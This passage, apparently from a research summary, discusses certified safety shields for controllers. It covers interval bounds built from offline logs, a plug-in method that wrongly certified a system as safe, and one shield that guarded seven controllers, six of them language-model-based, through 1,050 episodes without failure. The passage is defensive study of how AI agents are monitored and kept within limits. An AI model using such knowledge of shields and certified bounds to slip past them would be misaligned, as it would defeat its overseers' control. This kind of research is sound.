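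These experiments let the algorithm choose where to collect data, so the gaps would probably be larger with fixed logs that cover the new controller poorly. Baheri and Wei tested their bounds on logs whose collection they did not control, and the true risk stayed within the certified limit in every dataset. In one test, the logs from a file system contained no example of a particular hazard. A plug-in method certified the system as safe and then failed. The interval-based shield remained valid because the engineer lists the possible outcomes of each action in advance, and a row with too little data allows any distribution over that list.

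They also ran seven controllers behind one shield, six of them based on language models, and observed no unsafe outcome in 1,050 episodes. With no failures in that many independent episodes, the 95% upper limit on the average failure probability is about 0.3%. This supports the claim that one shield can serve many controllers, but it can't show how much the certified risk overstates the true risk.
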